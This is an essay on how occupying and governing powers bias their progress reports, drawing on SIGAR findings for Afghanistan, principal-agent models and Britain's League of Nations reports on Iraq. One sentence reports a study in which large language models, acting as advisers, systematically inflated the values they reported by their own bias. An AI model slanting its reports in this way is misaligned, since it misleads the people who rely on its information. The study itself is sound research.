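# Biased Official Reporting of Progress by Occupying and Governing Powers, and the Incentives Behind It

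## Who reports progress, to whom, and how bias is shown

On 8 July 2021, US President Joe Biden, in his *Remarks on United States Military Operations in Afghanistan*, described Afghanistan's 300,000 troops as "as well-equipped as any army in the world". The Taliban entered Kabul 38 days later. By then, six of the seven Afghan army corps had surrendered or dissolved, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an independent US watchdog.

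Governments that occupy or administer a territory, or that build up its army and police, usually have to report to someone on how the work is going. Britain reported on Iraq to the League of Nations in the 1920s, and the United States reported to its own Congress and public on the forces of South Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. Such reports have often been more optimistic than the accounts of people who were there. One common explanation is that officials have an incentive to report progress, because they are describing their own work to the people who pay for it. Another is that honest people misjudged a confusing situation. Both explanations can be true of the same war, and sometimes of the same report, so it helps to have separate terms for them.

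### Principals, agents and the reporting chain

Economists call the party that delegates a task the *principal* and the party that does it the *agent*. The agent knows more about the task than the principal, who has to rely on the agent's reports. In the Afghan war, Congress and the American public were principals and the Department of Defense was their agent. Within the department, a general is an agent of the government and a principal to the colonels below. Formal models show when an agent gains by shading a report, but these definitions are enough to trace how an observation is reported up the chain of command.

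In an invented example, a rural police company has 100 officers on its roster. Its foreign adviser reports that she counted 60 of them at morning parade, that she has heard the commander sells the company's fuel, and that patrols leave the station only when foreign troops go along. The provincial office must fit thirty such reports on one page, so it leaves out the unproven fuel allegation. Headquarters has to compare hundreds of units, so a staff officer there turns the page into a grade, such as "effective with advisers". Officials in the capital combine the grades into a percentage, which the defence ministry in the adviser's home country sends to the legislature alongside last year's lower figure. A minister then tells the public that the local police are taking over more of the work.

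The levels her note passed through make up the *reporting chain*. People at each level had an ordinary reason for what they did, since no legislator can read thousands of field notes. But they left out the forty absent officers and the fuel, and kept the part that showed progress.

*Foreign Assistance Lessons from Afghanistan* describes how pressure travels down the same chain. Its author, David Young, was deputy director of SIGAR's programme for drawing lessons from the war. Legislators told senior officials that Afghan forces were not improving fast enough. The officials passed the demand to their staffs, who passed it to the trainers working beside Afghan units. The trainers could not make those units improve any faster, so they changed how they measured improvement. Young adds that even a leader with integrity may accidentally teach subordinates that appearing to make progress matters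 more than making it. He draws on more than 1,200 interviews by his programme but does not say how many interviewees described this mechanism, and he writes as an overseer of the people involved.

The first observation in the reporting chain may also be poor before anyone slants it. Advisers in Afghanistan usually stayed six to twelve months, and SIGAR found that they could need up to three of those months to build a good working relationship with their Afghan counterparts. Many took an in-country course that lasted half a day. In one run of that course, only five of the 26 new arrivals had previously trained at a centre for advisers.

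### Outputs and outcomes

Suppose the government of the same invented territory sets out to build a police force of 10,000. After a year it reports that it has recruited 9,000 officers, put 8,000 of them through a course and opened 40 stations. These are *output measures*, which count what someone did or supplied. An *outcome measure* records what the effort achieved, such as whether traders can use the district road without paying bribes, whether anyone investigates a robbery, or whether a station holds out against an attack. Every output figure in the report can be correct while the outcomes get worse, for example if the new officers demand bribes and traders pay more to use the road as the force grows.

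John Sopko, then head of SIGAR, wrote in *Afghanistan Reconstruction* that US agencies were very good at measuring inputs, usually money spent, and decent at measuring outputs, such as clinics built or soldiers trained, but paid little attention to outcomes. He pointed out that a count of clinics does not show whether they have staff, medicine and power, let alone whether the people around them are healthier. SIGAR named a 2021 study of reconstruction contracts *The Risk of Doing the Wrong Thing Perfectly* after this danger. In a passage quoted in Reason magazine's *The Afghanistan Lessons America Refused To Learn*, SIGAR explained that a project that completed its required tasks would count as successful whether or not it had contributed to any larger goal.

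Output figures can also be ambiguous. SIGAR recounts that Afghanistan had 34,000 "trained" police in 2005, but only 3,900 of them had taken the basic eight-week course. The others had attended a two-week transition course. The US military itself reported this breakdown, so a careful reader could have seen what "trained" covered, though not from the total alone.

Agents have good reasons to prefer outputs. Outputs are easy to count, appear within a single tour of duty, and depend mostly on the agent's own effort, whereas a police station's survival depends partly on how many insurgents attack it. A senior US official who had tried measuring progress by troop numbers, levels of violence and control of territory told SIGAR that "none of it painted an accurate picture". Heavy use of output measures is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, but officials can still misjudge what outputs imply. In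 July 2021, Biden treated the numbers and equipment of the Afghan forces as proof of their capacity, and said in the same exchange that the open question was whether Afghan leaders would find the cohesion to use it.

### Five ways a report can diverge from conditions

The plainest form of bias is a statement the reporter knows to be false. Afghan commanders put "ghost soldiers" on their rosters, men who did not exist or did not serve, and pocketed their salaries. Sopko attributes the collapse of the army's 215th Corps in Helmand province largely to an overestimate of its strength based on such a roster. The officers higher up who copied the figure may well have done so in good faith.

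Officials can bias a report without writing anything untrue, by selecting favourable facts. The invented government above could report its 9,000 recruits and leave out the 3,000 officers who deserted. SIGAR's 2023 inquiry found that from 2009 to 2012, when the United States had sent extra troops, pressure to show gains often led to selective or overly positive reporting.

Changing the standard, either the rating scale or its threshold, can change the reported result while the thing rated stays the same. According to Young, the US military renamed its top grade for Afghan units from "independent" to "independent with advisers" in August 2011, and by February 2012 twelve army battalions had entered the top tier. The new label disclosed the advisers, but it spoiled the comparison over time that Congress had asked about. Scales sometimes need revision, and an agent can revise one honestly by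 rating the same units on both the old and new scales for a while and publishing both results.

An agent can also withhold data by never releasing a figure or by ceasing to release it. Young reports that the Department of Defense, after several changes of rating system, began to classify its assessments of Afghan units. An army has good reason to hide from its enemy which units are weak, but an agent under criticism may also want to hide this from its principal. Classification alone does not show which motive was behind it.

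The remaining kind of bias is sincere optimism, where the reporter believes a report that is more favourable than the evidence supports. Sopko (2020) told Congress that new staff kept arriving in Afghanistan "with the best of intentions" but knowing little or nothing of what their predecessors had done. Someone who stays a year mainly sees that year's changes, many of which he made himself. SIGAR also thought the rating systems were vulnerable to confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what fits one's expectations, because they required staff to assess their own performance or write subjective accounts. Young, who calls officials "experts at distortion", also says that many US staff were genuinely devoted to building Afghan institutions.

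Sincere optimism is not lying, because a lie in the ordinary sense requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. A sincere optimist may still be careless, and blameworthy if he brushed aside contrary evidence, and his principal ends up just as misinformed. Punishing false statements may deter a liar, but it has no effect on someone who thinks he is telling the truth. He needs longer experience of the place, or an outside assessor. Incentives can still bias sincere reports, because an organisation that promotes its most confident officers will receive confident reports without asking anyone to deceive.

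### Three tests for bias

Reporting is biased when it tends to err in a particular direction. A single wrong report may be bad luck, but three kinds of comparison can reveal bias.

The most direct way to show bias is to compare the official account with an *independent measurement* made at the time by someone who neither did the work nor answers to those who did. SIGAR came closer to this than most observers of the Afghan war. It sat outside every department, and no agency head could cancel its audits, according to its *Final Report* (2025). When that report came out, Gene Aloise, SIGAR's acting head, told reporters that the office's quarterly reports had recorded a growing number of districts falling to the Taliban, and that "you could predict the future" from them (Defense One, 2025). He was praising his own office's foresight four years after the Taliban takeover, so the evidence to set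 against the official account is the quarterly reports themselves.

SIGAR was also only partly independent of the Department of Defense. It drew much of its information from the department's answers to quarterly requests, and its staff travelled to dangerous places under US military escort. An error in the department's data could therefore appear in both accounts, so agreement between them would prove little. The two sides may also be measuring different things, since the number of districts a government holds is a poor guide to how well its battalions fight. And a watchdog whose task is to find waste has its own reasons to notice failure. Expert opinion is weaker evidence still. NPR's *Biden Defends Decision To Pull U.S. Troops From Afghanistan Despite Resurgent Taliban* (2021) reported scepticism from many experts on the day of Biden's remarks, which shows that a contrary judgement was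 available to him, but not that anyone had measured the Afghan army and found it inadequate.

Comparing an official's public reports with what they said in private tests their honesty rather than their accuracy. If an official wrote in a memorandum that a force was failing and told the legislature the same week that it was improving, sincere optimism cannot explain the difference. Such papers emerge slowly, and later recollections are weaker evidence. Several former senior officials told SIGAR that success, measured against US ambitions, may never have been achievable, but people who know how a war ended easily remember having doubted it. Congress set up the Afghanistan War Commission to study the whole war, and the commission's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) counts 381 formal interviews with 307 people by the end of July 2026. Departments were still handing over internal records that summer,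 and the commission had to accept briefings in place of some CIA documents. Its final report is due in August 2027.

Even when officials' private statements come to light, they need careful reading. A commander may sound gloomy in private because he wants more troops, and one official's private doubts do not prove that another official misled the public. A fair search for bias also counts the doubts that officials voiced openly. In 2014, for example, General Joseph Dunford, then commander of the international force in Afghanistan, told a Senate committee that Afghan forces would begin to deteriorate once coalition troops left, and that the only debate was about the pace.

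The remaining comparison needs many reports. A researcher subtracts what was really the case from what each report claimed. People judging honestly under uncertainty should sometimes err too high and sometimes too low. If ten reports are independent and each is as likely to err upwards as downwards, the chance that all ten err upwards is 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024. Sopko writes that US military plans "consistently" overestimated the capacity of the Afghan forces and underestimated the Taliban, though he offers this as a summary and gives no tally. He also quotes Eliot Cohen, a former senior State Department official, on the succession of commanders. Each began by saying that the task would be difficult and ended by claiming "irreversible momentum", and then his successor began by saying again that it would be difficult. If the momentum had been real, each successor should have started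 from a better position. Cohen's account is a caricature, but a researcher could check for the pattern without any outside measurement by reading the commanders' statements in order.

This calculation assumes that the reports' errors are independent, which is seldom true of reports from one chain. A single inflated roster or mistaken planning assumption pushes all ten upwards, so the ten errors count for little more than one. Critics can also create a one-sided pattern by collecting only the cases that ended badly and ignoring the gloomy forecasts that proved wrong. A pattern that survives these objections is good evidence of bias, but it doesn't establish motive, because sincere optimists also err upwards.

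Hindsight affects all three comparisons. SIGAR wrote that the collapse of 2021 exposed "a fragility concealed by years of confident assertions of progress", which could mean that the assertions were intended to hide the fragility or only that they had that effect. A later collapse does not prove that an earlier report was dishonest, because conditions may have changed in between. SIGAR found that the withdrawal of US troops, air strikes and maintenance contractors hastened the end. A unit that fought adequately with American air support in 2019 could have earned its grade and still have dissolved without that support. A reasonable forecast can also fail, as when someone puts the chance of a disaster at one in five and it happens.

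In *Remarks by President Biden on the End of the War in Afghanistan* (2021), given after the fall of Kabul, Biden said the assumption that the Afghan government would hold on for a time had "turned out not to be accurate". A president in his position would say this whether or not he had believed the assumption in July. Testimony to Congress by Robert Storch (2023), the Pentagon's inspector general, is better evidence of honest error. Citing a National Security Council report, he said the collapse came faster than US intelligence, the Afghan government or even the Taliban had expected. The Taliban had no motive to overstate the Afghan army's strength. But they were surprised by how fast the collapse came, and a force that everyone expected to last another year could still have been much weaker than its ratings.

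## Principal-agent models of biased reporting

An incentive to exaggerate leaves principals misinformed only if something also stops them from correcting for the exaggeration. If a legislature knew that its defence ministry inflated every figure by a tenth, for example, it could adjust the figures and the exaggeration would do no harm. Economists and political scientists have proposed several obstacles to such corrections, and a few lines of arithmetic can show how most of them work.

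### Reports that nobody can check

When an adviser judges a battalion to be "ready", a legislator usually has no way to verify the judgement. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled messages of this kind, which economists call *cheap talk*. A sender who knows the state of the world sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They found that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's divides the possible states into ranges and reveals only which range contains the true one. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof of the same theorem.

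Suppose the quality of a local police force is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An official in the field observes θ. The legislature at home does not, but it must choose a level of funding, a, and wants a to equal θ. Its loss is (a − θ)². The official wants funding to exceed θ by an amount b, so his loss is (a − θ − b)². Both sides know b, which measures their conflict of interest.

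If b = 0.1 and the legislature believed exact reports, an official who observed 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the funding he wanted. If the legislature learned to subtract 0.1, he would report 0.7. He would offset any such correction, so exact reports cannot remain credible.

A cruder scale can. Suppose the official says only "poor" or "good", with the division at some value t. On hearing "poor", the legislature provides the average of the lower range, t/2. On hearing "good", it provides the average of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. An official who observes exactly t must be indifferent between the two words, so the funding he wants, t + b, has to lie halfway between those two amounts:

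t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, and therefore t = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the division falls at 0.3. The legislature provides 0.15 after "poor" and 0.65 after "good". An official who observes 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each. He prefers to say "poor" if he observes anything lower than 0.3 and "good" if he observes anything higher.

With b = 0.1, the official could not credibly use a third word. Jain and Roy (2026) show in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that, in general, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. Three ranges would therefore have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to 1 only if x is negative. Three messages require b to be below 1/12, or about 0.083, and two require it to be below 1/4. At b = 0.25, the formula for t gives zero, so the "poor" range disappears, the official says "good" whatever he sees, and the legislature learns nothing.

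With b = 0.1, the official describes 70% of possible forces as good, including some that are worse than average. The legislature knows that forces described as "good" average 0.65, so its estimates are right on average but imprecise. Their mean squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if the legislature heard nothing and zero if it heard the exact truth. The official also loses from this imprecision, because he has to live with funding that does not fit the force. As Jain and Roy point out, both sides prefer the equilibrium with more messages, so an official may have reason to welcome anything that makes his reports more credible.

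Cheap talk can therefore explain vague reports, but not years of excessive optimism, which require the principal to underestimate b. A legislature that wrongly took b to be zero would accept the report of 0.6 from the official who had observed 0.5, and would make the same mistake almost every time.

People are also more candid than the model predicts. In laboratory versions of the game, they reveal less as interests diverge, as predicted, but often reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows, according to research summarised in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the sender's role to large language models and found the same tendency, but stronger. The language models generally stated the true value plus b, so a receiver who knew b could subtract it and recover the truth.

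### How to read silence

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the official can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) explains that other theories assume the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Those theories are closer to the position of a ministry that holds audited figures and must decide which to publish. Kartik's own model falls between the two, since his sender can lie at a cost.

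Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can conceal data about his product but cannot falsify it, perhaps because the law forbids falsification. The same argument applies to a ministry that wants the legislature to think well of a police force and holds an audited score for it, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. If the legislature assumed that an unpublished score was average, 50, the ministry would publish any score above 50. The legislature would then infer that an unpublished score was between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so the ministry would gain by publishing anything above 25. The same reasoning applies at 12.5 and so on, until the ministry publishes every score above zero.

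Milgrom's proof is more general. The salesman can always publish all his data, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as full publication would. If some reports left the buyer with a higher opinion than the data justified, the buyer would overestimate quality on average, because none would leave the buyer with a lower one. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy does not make that mistake, so no report can raise his opinion above what the data justify, and the salesman gains nothing by withholding data. In equilibrium the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be.

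This result suggests that a legislature has little to fear from selective reporting if Milgrom's conditions hold. Communication must cost nothing, and the buyer in his model must be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) shows that the argument fails when the receiver is unsure whether the sender has the information.

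Suppose there is an even chance that nobody audited the police force. Call the score that the legislature infers from silence s. The ministry publishes scores above s and withholds the rest. Silence now comes either from a ministry with no audit, in which case the best guess is 50, or from one with a score between 0 and s, which averages s/2. Weighting the two by how likely they are gives

s = (50 + (s/100) × (s/2)) / (1 + s/100),

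and the solution is about 41. The ministry can hide every score below 41, and the legislature will treat a force that scored 5 as though it had scored 41.

Military secrecy has a similar effect, because when a ministry classifies both good and bad ratings, a legislature can infer little from the ministry's silence.

Limited attention is another obstacle. In Milgrom's example, if a salesman has fifty observations and the buyer can absorb only five, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the five most favourable. The buyer knows this and assumes that the other forty-five are no better than the worst of the five he has seen. A minister with a one-page summary is in much the same position, but he will be badly misled if he takes the facts in it for a typical sample.

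All of this assumes that the published data are true. Milgrom's sceptical buyer has no defence against a roster of ghost soldiers.

### Measures that change the work

An agent usually also affects the conditions he reports on, and the measure his superiors judge him by can change what he does. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Milgrom and Bengt Holmström, models this problem. An agent divides his time between two tasks, such as recruiting police and stopping them from taking bribes, and his tiredness depends only on the total hours he works. The principal can count recruits but cannot observe bribes, so any bonus has to depend on recruits alone. An extra hour of recruiting then earns the agent something, while an extra hour of stopping bribes is just as tiring and earns nothing, so he spends all his time recruiting, however small the bonus.

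Suppose an official has ten hours to divide between recruiting police and keeping them honest, and the force is worth only as much as the smaller of the two efforts, because it needs both officers and honesty to be useful. An even split gives a value of 5. If he receives a bonus for recruitment alone, he spends all ten hours on it, which doubles the number of recruits but reduces the value of the force to zero. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if an agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the principal may do best to pay him a flat wage, even when one of the tasks is easy to measure.

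Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, adapted this kind of model to armies at war. They argue that a principal wants a metric that both shows him how the war is going and gives the agent a reason to do the right thing. In their example, the enemy may be weak or strong, and the agent observes which and chooses between a direct and an indirect attack. The principal sees only the metric, not the enemy's strength or the attack, and he will end the war once he is sure that the value of the outcome is at least 10.

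| Attack | Enemy | Value to the principal | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Weak | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct | Strong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Indirect | Weak | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Indirect | Strong | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The principal prefers a direct attack on a weak enemy, which is worth 20 rather than 0, and an indirect attack on a strong one, which is worth 5 rather than 2. An agent who maximises metric 1 makes both choices. But the metric then equals 1 in either case, so the principal cannot tell an outcome worth 20 from one worth 5, and he keeps fighting even when he has won.

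Under metric 2, the agent attacks a weak enemy indirectly, because that scores 1 instead of 0, and a strong enemy directly, because that scores 2 instead of 1. Both choices are wrong. The principal can still infer the enemy's strength from the score, since 1 means the enemy is weak and 2 means the enemy is strong. Better data would not help this principal, who already knows the enemy's strength and what the agent did, and who caused the wrong choices by choosing this metric.

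Blanken and Lepore offer a compromise metric, which scores 2 for a direct attack on a weak enemy, 0 for an indirect attack on a weak enemy, and 1 for either attack on a strong enemy. When the enemy is weak, the agent chooses the right attack and the principal knows that he has won, but when the enemy is strong, the agent has no reason to prefer the right attack.

### Why uncertainty about motives produces optimism

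Blanken and Lepore's main result concerns a principal who, unlike the one in the example, is not sure whether the agent is chasing the metric. The principal assigns probability μ to an agent who pursues the principal's own goal whatever the metric, and probability 1 − μ to one who maximises the metric.

Suppose the metric is the number of trained battalions and it reads 70. An agent who cared only about winning would have reached 70 as a by-product of real success, which the principal would value at 70. An agent who chased the number would have reached it with a force worth only 30. If μ is 0.6, the principal's estimate is

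0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54.

If the agent was trying to raise the number, the true value is 30 and the principal has overestimated it by 24. The error equals μ times the gap between the two values, so the more he trusts the agent, the more he overestimates. Blanken and Lepore prove this for a wide class of metrics, provided that circumstances that raise the metric also raise the true value when the agent's actions stay the same. They also show that a principal who trusts the agent too much will pick a metric with too much emphasis on information and too little on incentives.

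The result holds only when the agent is chasing the metric. If he is loyal, the true value is 70, and the same principal underestimates it by 16. If 60% of agents are loyal, as the principal believes, his errors cancel out over many wars. The model therefore explains a pattern of optimism only if agents chase metrics more often than their principals suppose. Blanken and Lepore argue that this was true of the American body count in Vietnam, but they chose that case to illustrate the model, so it cannot also test it. They set aside falsified counts, which would make the error larger.

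Soldiers may well object to being described as agents in this sense. Economists usually assume that an agent prefers to do as little as possible for his pay, while professional officers spend years learning to put the service ahead of themselves. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1957 that an officer does not act primarily from economic motives. Blanken and Lepore accept this, and in their model the agent always uses all his resources, so the principal worries only about where he directs them. The rewards are medals, unit citations, promotions and good postings. Since the agent works at full effort anyway, even a tiny reward is enough to determine where he directs that effort.

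Their answer also covers officers with no interest in promotion. An agent may pursue the metric because he does not know what would serve the principal's real goal. A captain ordered to "stabilise" a district may have no idea how patrols or wells contribute to that, but he knows that headquarters wants forty patrols a month. He can be entirely devoted and still produce the same misleading figures as a careerist. This answers the objection about laziness, but it makes motive even harder to establish from the figures.

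Blanken and Lepore contrast Vietnam with the Second World War, when they think American soldiers and their government wanted the same thing and knew roughly how to get it. They borrow part of the explanation from Steven Kerr's 1975 article on organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. Conscripts in the Second World War served until it was over, so they had to win to go home, whereas a soldier in Vietnam went home after a one-year tour whether or not his side was winning.

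### Distortion within the hierarchy

Blanken and Lepore treat the army as a single agent, and acknowledge that it is really a huge organisation with agency problems of its own. Gordon Tullock had examined those in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), where he argued that small distortions accumulate as information passes up a hierarchy. Suppose that a province has 10,000 effective soldiers and that each of five levels raises the estimate by 5%. The capital receives a figure of

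10,000 × 1.05<sup>5</sup> = 12,763,

which is 28% too high. Nobody in the chain has done more than round up a little. With ten levels the excess would be 63%.

If officials in the capital knew that each of the five levels added 5%, they could divide the reported figure by 1.28 to recover the true one. If they knew only that each level added between nothing and 10%, the total excess could be anything from zero to 61%, and no single correction would work. Tullock's arithmetic also applies to understatement. If officers at five levels each want reinforcements and each lower an estimate by 5%, the final figure is 23% too low. A long chain therefore magnifies whatever bias its members share, but this does not explain why they would share an optimistic one.

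*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) offers a possible reason why subordinates report what their superiors already believe. A superior often cannot check a report against the truth, so he judges it by whether it agrees with what he has found out himself. Suppose that a colonel has toured a district and rated it 70 out of 100, while his captain's patrols suggest 40. If the captain's performance rating falls with the square of the distance between his report and the colonel's impression, his best report is his best guess at that impression. If he knows that the colonel thinks 70, he reports 70, and the colonel takes this as confirmation. If he has no idea what the colonel thinks, his own evidence is his best guide to the colonel's impression, so he reports honestly.

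A superior could stop rewarding agreement, but then subordinates would have less reason to collect evidence. In Prendergast's model, reports lean toward what the superior already believes, so a pessimistic colonel receives pessimistic reports. The model predicts optimistic reports where superiors have already committed themselves to success, as when a general has just told the legislature that his plan is working.

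### Leaders who fight on

George Downs and David Rocke, in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), moved the problem to the top, with voters as the principal and the national leader as their agent. Imagine a war that has gone badly enough for voters to remove the leader if he ends it now. Withdrawal would cost the country a further 10. Fighting on has a 20% chance of a victory worth 20 and an 80% chance of a defeat that costs 30, for an expected result of

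0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 30 = −20.

The country would do better to withdraw, but the leader is certain to lose office if he withdraws and has a 20% chance of keeping it if he fights on. If he fights on and suffers a larger defeat, he is no worse off than if he had withdrawn, because he loses office in both cases.

Downs and Rocke's argument about the decision to continue a war also applies to reporting. Voters who knew that the chance of victory was 20% would want to stop, so a leader who means to continue gains by making it look higher. In this example, fighting on serves the country once the chance exceeds 40%. A leader who sincerely put it at 50% would make the same decision and give the same speeches as one who put it at 20% and was gambling with other people's lives, so only their private estimates could distinguish them.

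### Two agency relations

A government that builds up a foreign army is the principal in two agency relationships. It delegates fighting to the local force, and it delegates building that force to its own officers and officials.

Biddle (2017), in *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations*, analyses the relation between donor and local force. The donor wants a competent army that keeps out of politics. A government that fears a coup may see such an army as a greater danger than the insurgents, so it hands out commands, training places and equipment to secure loyalty. As evidence, Biddle reports that the more closely a state votes with the United States at the United Nations, the less likely it is to receive American military aid. This correlation suggests that donors tend to work with partners who want something different, though it does not show what any particular government does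 with the aid.

The donor also struggles to monitor the recipient. It works through a local army to keep its own numbers down, so it has few people on the spot, and the recipient country's press and auditors are often too weak to fill the gap. Paying by results does not solve the problem, since the donor cannot easily tell whether an army lost a battle because it neglected its training or because it met a stronger enemy. The donor can threaten to withdraw aid, but to keep up support at home, its government tends to describe the ally as vital to national security, and the ally will then doubt that the aid could ever stop. *Small Footprint, Small Payoff* (Biddle, Macdonald and Baker, 2018) concludes that even intrusive and conditional assistance achieves modest results, and that American assistance is rarely intrusive or conditional.

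In an article that Sangam republished, Rachel Tecott, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, argues that US military advisers mostly rely on persuasion, although the United States could make aid conditional, because the military wants to keep its programmes running. A threat to cut off a unit would interrupt the training schedule and might attract attention in Washington. According to Tecott, reports home often stress overall progress and good relations, name particular shortages that more money could fix, such as poor logistics, and play down the local partner's lack of resolve, which money cannot fix. If she is right, the number of problems in a report is a poor test of its candour, because an agency may openly report failings that justify a larger budget.

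The adviser is part of both relations. Bryce Loidolt and Edward Ballanco, writing for the Modern War Institute, drew on interviews with scores of former advisers in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some had learned to press units to cooperate by threatening to expose them as substandard in official assessments. Loidolt and Ballanco present this as a success, and it may have improved some units. But an adviser who makes this bargain has to leave out the bad mark when the unit gives in, and his headquarters may read the resulting rating as a measure of how well the unit can fight. The same assessment then serves as both an incentive for the unit and information for headquarters, which creates the conflict Blanken and Lepore describe.

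Scholars sometimes merge the two relations. Rittinger (2012), in *The Risks of Outsourcing Security*, treats American civilians and officers together as one principal and foreign soldiers as the agent. This suits his question of how American officials have understood those soldiers, but it leaves out the officers' reports to the civilians. He also criticizes agency theory for taking the conflict of interest as given, as every model here does. American ideas about what was wrong with foreign soldiers changed repeatedly over a century, from supposed racial inferiority in the early 1900s to human rights abuses after Vietnam. A principal who misunderstands how his agent's interests differ from his own will correct the agent's reports in the wrong way.

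### Four predictions

If these models are right, bias should rise when superiors judge reporters by the results they report. The clearest evidence would come from a measure that existed for some time before careers or funding depended on it. If the figures jump once they start to matter, biased reporting is a likely cause. But governments attach consequences to the things they care about, and may also work harder on them, so real improvement could produce the same jump. Telling biased reporting from real improvement requires an independent measurement.

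Bias should also be worse when tours are short. A commander who leaves after a year will be gone when a unit he overrated collapses, and his successor will have to explain the failure. Ignorance would also make reports less accurate on short tours, since people on them know less about the country. The timing of the errors may help distinguish the two explanations. An officer who wants credit for improvement has reason to follow the pattern Eliot Cohen described, reporting difficulty at first and momentum later, so his reports should become more inflated over his tour. If inexperience is to blame, they should become more accurate.

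More levels between the observer and the principal should increase the bias. A researcher can test this by following one fact, such as the number of men present in a battalion, from the adviser's notes to the published report. Honest summarising loses detail and introduces errors in both directions. Tullock's explanation fits better if the figure rises at nearly every step, and Prendergast's if it rises mainly at the level of a commander with a known opinion.

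Finally, bias should fall when outsiders can check. If an inspector can count the men on parade, the principal can verify the agent's claim about troop numbers. If a legislature knows an inspection took place but nobody publishes the result, it can infer that the result was probably unfavorable. Researchers have tested the prediction that outside checks reduce bias, using experiments with auditors. But outside checks seldom cover everything, and Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning suggests that agents will shift their bias to whatever goes unchecked. A ministry that knows inspectors will count soldiers but not assess their leaders has reason to report the number of soldiers accurately and be too optimistic about their leadership.

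## Britain's reports on Iraq to the League of Nations, 1920–1932

After the First World War, countries on the winning side governed fourteen former German and Ottoman territories under *mandates* from the League of Nations. Each mandate required the governing country to act on behalf of inhabitants whom Article 22 of the League's Covenant described as "not yet able to stand by themselves", and to report to the League every year. The Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of experts in Geneva, examined the reports, questioned a representative of the governing country and advised the League's Council.

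Britain accepted the mandate for Iraq in April 1920. The Covenant treated the former Ottoman provinces as almost ready for independence, so Britain's task was to advise an Iraqi government until the country could manage alone. British officials installed a king, Faisal, in 1921, and Britain signed a treaty of alliance with Iraq the following year. The League Council adopted this treaty in 1924 to apply Article 22 to Iraq, according to Evans (1932) in *The Emancipation of Iraq from the Mandates System*. Iraq joined the League on 3 October 1932. No other mandated territory became an independent state under the League, according to the Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*, a summary of work by the historian Susan Pedersen.

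The League was the principal and Britain its agent, and the Commission had few ways to check what Britain told it. It had no right to inspect Iraq, and petitions from Iraqis usually reached it through the British government, which attached its own comments. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931) describe in detail how the Commission decided what to believe.

### The Special Report

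In November 1929, Britain announced that it would recommend Iraq for League membership in 1932. The Commission asked for fuller information about Iraq's "political maturity". In January 1931 the British foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, promised a comprehensive account, but regretted that the Commission had not said more precisely what it wanted to know. Officials then produced the *Special Report by His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom* (1931), 331 pages on Iraq's progress since 1920. Their government had already announced its conclusion and a date for acting on it. Prendergast's model predicts that subordinates in this position will lean towards what their superiors believe.

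Britain's stated aim was a self-governing state with fixed frontiers, friendly neighbours and stable legislative, judicial and administrative systems. It claimed to have achieved this, and added that it had never made leaving conditional on reaching an ideal standard. As evidence of self-government, it reported that the Iraqi cabinet had passed 439 resolutions since January 1930 and that the High Commissioner, Sir Francis Humphrys, Britain's chief representative in Baghdad, had needed to comment on only 38 of them. Humphrys told the Commission that this showed how seldom he gave advice, but he also said he had sometimes discussed a subject with ministers before the cabinet voted. The low figure could therefore mean that ministers governed on their own, or that they had learned to consult him before voting.

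Britain did report weaknesses. It praised a "remarkable advance in efficiency" in the army but described the officers as somewhat lacking in energy and resource. It called the police "highly satisfactory" after warning of possible political interference, and it admitted that some Iraqi officials had proved unworthy of their responsibility. The regular annual reports also contained unwelcome facts. In November 1930, the British representative told the Commission that the latest one recorded no progress on settling the frontier with Syria, according to minutes published by the League of Nations (1930).

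Britain's Special Report described an improvement in public security over ten years but left out the number of murders. Julius Ruppel, a German member of the Commission, noticed the omission because he had seen the annual report for 1929, which recorded 1,025 murders, up from 700 in 1928, and only ten death sentences. Humphrys replied that murders had fallen by 56 in 1930, which would still leave 969. The rise since 1928 may partly reflect better police records, so it does not prove that Iraq had become more dangerous. But Britain had published an unfavourable figure in a routine report and omitted it from the report on which Iraq's independence depended. Ruppel could challenge the omission only because he knew the figure existed, and Milgrom's argument about verifiable disclosure requires the same condition.

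### Kurds, Assyrians and their petitions

Arabs dominated the Iraqi government. Many Kurds, who lived mainly in the northern mountains, and many Assyrians, a Christian people who included refugees from Turkey, feared what would happen when Britain left. Humphrys openly told the Commission that he had found anxiety about the future everywhere on his five visits to the Kurdish districts that spring. He also said that the Kurds had few specific grievances against the government.

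He brought figures for the officials working in Kurdish areas at the end of 1930:

| Province | Officials | Kurds | Non-Kurds without good Kurdish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul (Kurdish areas) | 152 | 52 | 25 |
| Arbil | 199 | 115 | 25 |
| Kirkuk | 232 | 42 | 39 |
| Sulaimaniya | 173 | 125 | 11 |
| Total | 756 | 334 | 100 |

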